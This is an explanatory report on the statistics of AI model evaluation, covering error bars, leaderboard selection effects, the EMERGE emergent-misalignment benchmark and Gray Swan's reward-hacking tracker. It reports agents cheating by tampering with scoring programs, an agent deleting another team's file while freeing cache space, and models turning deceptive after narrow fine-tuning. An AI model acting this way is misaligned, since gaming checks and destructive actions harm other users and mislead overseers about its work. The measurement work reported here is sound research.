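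Averaging several responses per prompt makes even smaller differences detectable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Pairing the models' results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many responses per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with correct answers, so the reduction may differ when judges rate preference or safety.

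Comparing two models more precisely doesn't provide evidence about the methods used to train them, as Reimers and Gurevych showed by comparing a method with itself. Wang found the same problem with language models that differed only in their training seeds. On one question-answering benchmark, paired tests gave significant differences more often than chance variation in the questions would produce. With only one run of each method, a very precise paired test makes it easier to mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the method.

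Prompts can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. The remedy is to add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)² )

A formula that accounts for related questions roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, the standard error was 1.9 times as large as the usual figure. To compare two methods, researchers apply the same formula to the differences between their scores.

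Safety test prompts often come in related groups. In the jailbreak study, 1,212 of the prompts reused 300 underlying requests. Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a group, so an error bar that treats 20 responses to each of 3,212 prompts as 64,240 independent observations will be too narrow.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Error bars for a single model or method are also valid only if nobody chose it for its high score. Reporting the best of several training seeds inflates a score, just as a longer tuning search does. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2.1 points, the best of five runs is typically about 2.4 points above the method's average.

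Chance differences between scores also affect rankings on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with overlapping confidence intervals, and four other models ranked between them. A developer allowed to publish only the better score would have gained places without improving the model. The researchers also counted 27 private variants from Meta on the site between January and March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4.

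On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that choosing the top score inflated that score by 0.9 points. The leading score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These estimates cover only luck in the choice of tasks, so any effect of variation between training runs would be additional.

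Small tests make the problem worse because chance affects each score more. For example, Sun's 100-question comparison of truthfulness methods could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more.

As with tuning, the safeguard is to retrain the winner with new seeds, score it on fresh prompts, and report the result even if it is worse. In the validation experiments for *SOTA or Luck?*, first-place scores were off by 2.38 points on average compared with the winners' scores on tasks not used for the ranking. The paper's statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

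## Comparing finished models built on different base models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can train another alignment method on the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, because neither company releases the weights. Outside researchers who want to know which company's alignment training works better can therefore compare only the finished models. They can still rule out some explanations for a gap between those models, but each way of doing so relies on an assumption that can fail, and most require more access than closed systems allow.

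### Each model against its own starting checkpoint

If developers publish scores from before and after alignment training, readers can compare how much each model's score changed instead of comparing final scores. This subtracts any advantage a base model already had on the test. The comparison assumes that both base models would respond about equally to the same training, which the experiments with random rewards on Qwen and Llama give good reason to doubt. It also assumes that a change of a given size means the same thing at any starting score.

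Often it doesn't. A model that goes from 50% to 60% on a test has fixed a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 85% to 95% has fixed two thirds of them, and those were probably on harder questions. The choice of scale can even decide which method looks better. In this invented example, two methods reduce the share of harmful responses:

| | Before | After | Points removed | Share removed | Odds divided by |
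|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 30 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Model B | 10% | 4% | 6 | 60% | 2.7 |

Model A's method produces the larger reduction in percentage points and in odds, while model B's removes a larger share of harmful responses. Model B's harmful response rate could not have fallen by 30 points because it started at 10%.

EMERGE, a benchmark from November 2026, deals with unequal starting scores by dividing each change by the room available. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built it to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. So EMERGE measures harm from fine-tuning, not the benefit of an alignment method, but the arithmetic problem is the same. If r is the rate of some bad behaviour in the starting model and r′ is the rate after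 fine-tuning, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 10% to 55% and a rise from 50% to 75% both give 0.5, because each uses up half of the remaining room. The formula doesn't work well for decreases. A method that eliminated a behaviour would get −1 if the starting rate was 50% but only −0.11 if it was 10%. For decreases, it makes more sense to divide by the starting rate, r.

The team took eight open-weight models that had already been instruction-tuned and fine-tuned each one on each of 13 datasets. They then measured eight behaviours with up to 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

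| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent responses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
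| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Normalised shifts are easy to misread without the raw rates. Gemma 4 31B's deception shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, because the models' starting rates for deception were already between 46% and 70%. A paper that reports normalised shifts should also print the raw rates, as Domingues and colleagues do.

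For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained a control copy of each model on the same prompts with good responses. The control copies barely changed, which is strong evidence that the bad responses caused the harm, rather than fine-tuning on those prompts.

This approach can fail when architectures differ, because identical settings can train one model less strongly than another. Qwen3.8 27B's rate of misaligned responses barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%. This could mean that the model is very robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less effect on it. They trained every model with LoRA, and in this one the added matrices reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different design.

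The coherence column is another reason for caution, because the shifts count only coherent responses and Qwen3 8B produced over a quarter fewer of them after training. Its before and after scores therefore come from different selections of responses. Each combination of model and dataset also had just one training run, so the published intervals don't include variation between training runs.

For closed systems, the main obstacle is that the starting checkpoint isn't available. An older release from the same company is a poor substitute, because the company may have changed the base model, the data and the method between releases.

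### Public models that share a base

Several organisations have post-trained the same open base model and released the resulting models, so researchers can compare methods on a shared base without training anything. They need to find the checkpoints, confirm that the base is the same, and test the models under the same settings. The comparison isolates the method only if the developers' recipes were otherwise alike, which they hardly ever are.

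*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models built on Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's Instruct model, two checkpoints from the Tülu 3 project (one after DPO and one after RLVR), and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its responses). In each of 1.6 million short conversations, one model replied to a forum post and another replied to that reply. The team used a list of 18 cues to detect hedging, or softening a claim, in the last paragraph of the second reply. The table shows the percentage of second replies that hedged.

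| First reply from | Meta Instruct replies | Tülu 3 DPO replies | Tülu 3 RLVR replies | R1 distilled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3 RLVR | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1 distilled | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

The distilled model hedged in 34% of its replies to itself and in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. That 18.2-point difference is larger than any hedging gap the team found among chat models from four different families. But the title's claim about recipes and families depends heavily on this one reasoning model. For the other three responders, changing the first speaker shifted the hedging rate by at most 8 points.

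The Tülu columns are more useful for judging a method's effect. The Tülu team trained its RLVR model from the DPO model, so the two checkpoints differ by a single training stage. Their hedging rates differ by no more than 2 points in any row, so RLVR on its training problems apparently had little effect on hedging. Meta's model hedged 11 to 20 points more often than the Tülu DPO model, but we can't attribute that gap to any particular stage.

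Zhang and colleagues define a recipe as the algorithm, the training data, the developer's choices about what to keep, and any output format that the training teaches. Meta's Instruct model and the distilled model differ in all four. If the distilled model hedges less, the cause could be supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning examples, DeepSeek-R1's style, or the long reasoning it produces before answering.

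Format alone can greatly affect the measured difference between models. Among variants from the same family, the share of first replies with hedging differed by up to 76.5 percentage points when the team scored the whole reply, but by up to 19.5 when it scored the final paragraph. Reasoning models often write out their doubts before they answer, which probably explains much of the difference. A longer text also has more chances to contain one of the 18 cues.

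The measurements are also rough. On the Llama models, the cue list agreed with an LLM judge at a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hedging is a matter of style, so these results don't show which model is safer or more honest.

### The same preparation for every model

A developer can train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses without showing it the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why some model families seem better than others. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before scoring it, so that all the models have similar preparation. With this adjustment, new and old models followed the same scaling law (the curve that relates a model's scale to its score), according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

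Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree about which models are better. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without preparation, according to a post by Zhang (2026), and 0.76 after it, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before preparation and 12% after.

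Halving the disagreement is a large improvement for anyone choosing a model to fine-tune. It suggests that unequal practice had distorted the old rankings, though it doesn't prove that the new ones are correct, since two benchmarks can agree and both be wrong.

The procedure assumes that the preparation evens out practice and changes nothing else, which is a poor assumption for alignment. Suppose one method taught a model to refuse dangerous requests and another method failed to. Fine-tuning both models on a thousand good refusals before testing them could erase the difference the test was supposed to measure. The EMERGE results are also a warning here, because the same fine-tuning changed some models' behaviour drastically and left others almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that direct evaluation remains useful for judging how a model performs as deployed, which is usually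 the purpose of a safety test.

The choice of training data is another problem. When Wang and Heckel prepared one small Qwen model with four sets of 1,000 reasoning examples, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. Their alternative, from March 2026, is the reinforcement learning procedure described earlier, which needs one labelled question and otherwise relies on majority votes. Changing the labelled question moved the score by less than 1 point. On one small model, the procedure took about 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with about 32 times for preparation with SFT.

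The reinforcement learning version also changed the rankings. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, rose from 0.58 under direct evaluation to 0.91 after preparation. Rankings on GSM8K and a closely related test already agreed well before preparation and still agreed afterwards.

Some of the shrinking gaps need checking. A Llama base model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, while a version that another team had trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. A model would not usually get worse with extra practice on the test, but the starting figures came from the original paper, so part of the change probably reflects a different test setup.

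Majority voting can also fail badly. When Wang and Heckel left out the labelled question on a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Majority voting seems particularly risky on tests of truthfulness, because it would reward a popular misconception if the model usually repeats it.

All of these versions involve changing the model's weights. Outsiders can't do that to most closed systems. Where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can't see what else happens during the process.

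### Adjusting for general capability

Capable models tend to do better on many safety tests because the tests require knowledge or careful reading. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. It used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on capability benchmarks into a single number, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, and then checked how closely that number correlated with each safety benchmark. The correlation with TruthfulQA was strong, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on honesty. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

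These correlations come from the models of 2024, but the method is easy to repeat and needs only test scores, so it works for closed systems too. To turn it into an adjustment, an analyst can fit a line through many models and see how far each one lies from it:

adjusted score = y − (a + b·C)

where y is the safety score, C is the capability score, and a and b come from the fitted line. A model above the line does better on the safety test than its capability would predict.

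The adjustment assumes that capability affects the safety score in the same way for every model and that the alignment method doesn't affect capability. The second assumption is doubtful because a method may work partly by making the model more capable. Suppose truthfulness scores typically rise by half a point for each point of capability, and a method that teaches a model to check its facts raises capability by 8 points and truthfulness by 6. The adjustment attributes 4 of those 6 points to capability and only 2 to the method, although the method produced all 6. The length correction for win rates has the same weakness when a longer answer is a better one.

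The effect of adjusting for capability depends on whether researchers measure it before or after alignment training. Adjusting for the starting checkpoint's capability removes the advantage of a better base model and leaves the method's contribution. Adjusting for the finished model's capability removes some of both. With closed systems, analysts can test only the finished model, so they can't tell how much of its capability was there before alignment training.

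The line can also mislead, because companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. If so, b would include the effect of that spending, and the adjustment would subtract gains that the training produced. With 20 models from a handful of developers, it is hard to separate the effect of capability from the effect of safety training.

EMERGE (Domingues et al.) measured capability separately, with three tests that need no judge, and flagged a result as doubtful if capability fell by more than 5 points while misalignment rose. This requires no assumption about the slope, but the 5-point limit is arbitrary and the three tests can miss a loss of some other skill.

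Two models crossed the limit. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points of capability and had by far the largest shift in behaviour, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost capability. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much capability but had nearly the same shift as Gemma 3 12B, which lost none. Capability loss therefore can't fully explain the shifts. It remains a concern for behaviours such as hallucination, where a wrong answer may mean the model has lost knowledge rather than become less honest.

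### Cheating rates in the Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using.

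| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The results are convincing evidence that the finished models at the top and bottom of the table differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 62 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and with 25 scenarios its standard error is at most about 10 points, or somewhat more if scenarios in the same environment produce similar behaviour. Models ranked next to each other are much harder to separate. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which comes close to Astra's rate at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other.

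Someone choosing an agent for similar work has good reason to prefer Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, whatever caused the difference. That preference applies only to this kind of failure, since Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

These rates don't establish that OpenAI has a better method for preventing cheating than Google does. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from the same developer, yet their rates differ by almost 55 points. Within the Gemini 4 generation alone, rates ran from 8.0% to 19.5%. The developer's name therefore predicts little about the rate and even less about the method. Google may have changed its alignment training between 3.8 Flash and Neon, used a stronger base model, removed flawed tasks that had been rewarding cheating, or done all of these, and the scores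 can't show which.

Adjusting for capability wouldn't resolve this, because greater capability could raise or lower the cheating rate. A stronger agent can finish more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at finding loopholes. Gray Swan could learn more by closing the loopholes to see which scenarios each model can complete honestly, then reopening them and comparing cheating rates on the scenarios both models can complete. That would still be a comparison of the models rather than of how their developers trained them.

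Preparing every model in advance on similar scenarios would defeat the purpose of the test, because it would change the models' default behavior. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that users want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default". Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them directly, but they can still train on similar tasks.

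The most important missing figures are the models' scores before alignment training. If the checkpoint behind GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 2% of runs before that training, the training lowered its rate by little more than 1 percentage point. If the checkpoint behind Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 95% of runs, its training lowered the rate by 32 points, and the model still came last. Both starting rates are invented, but the published scores don't rule them out. If they were correct, the model with the worst result would have had the training that reduced cheating the most.
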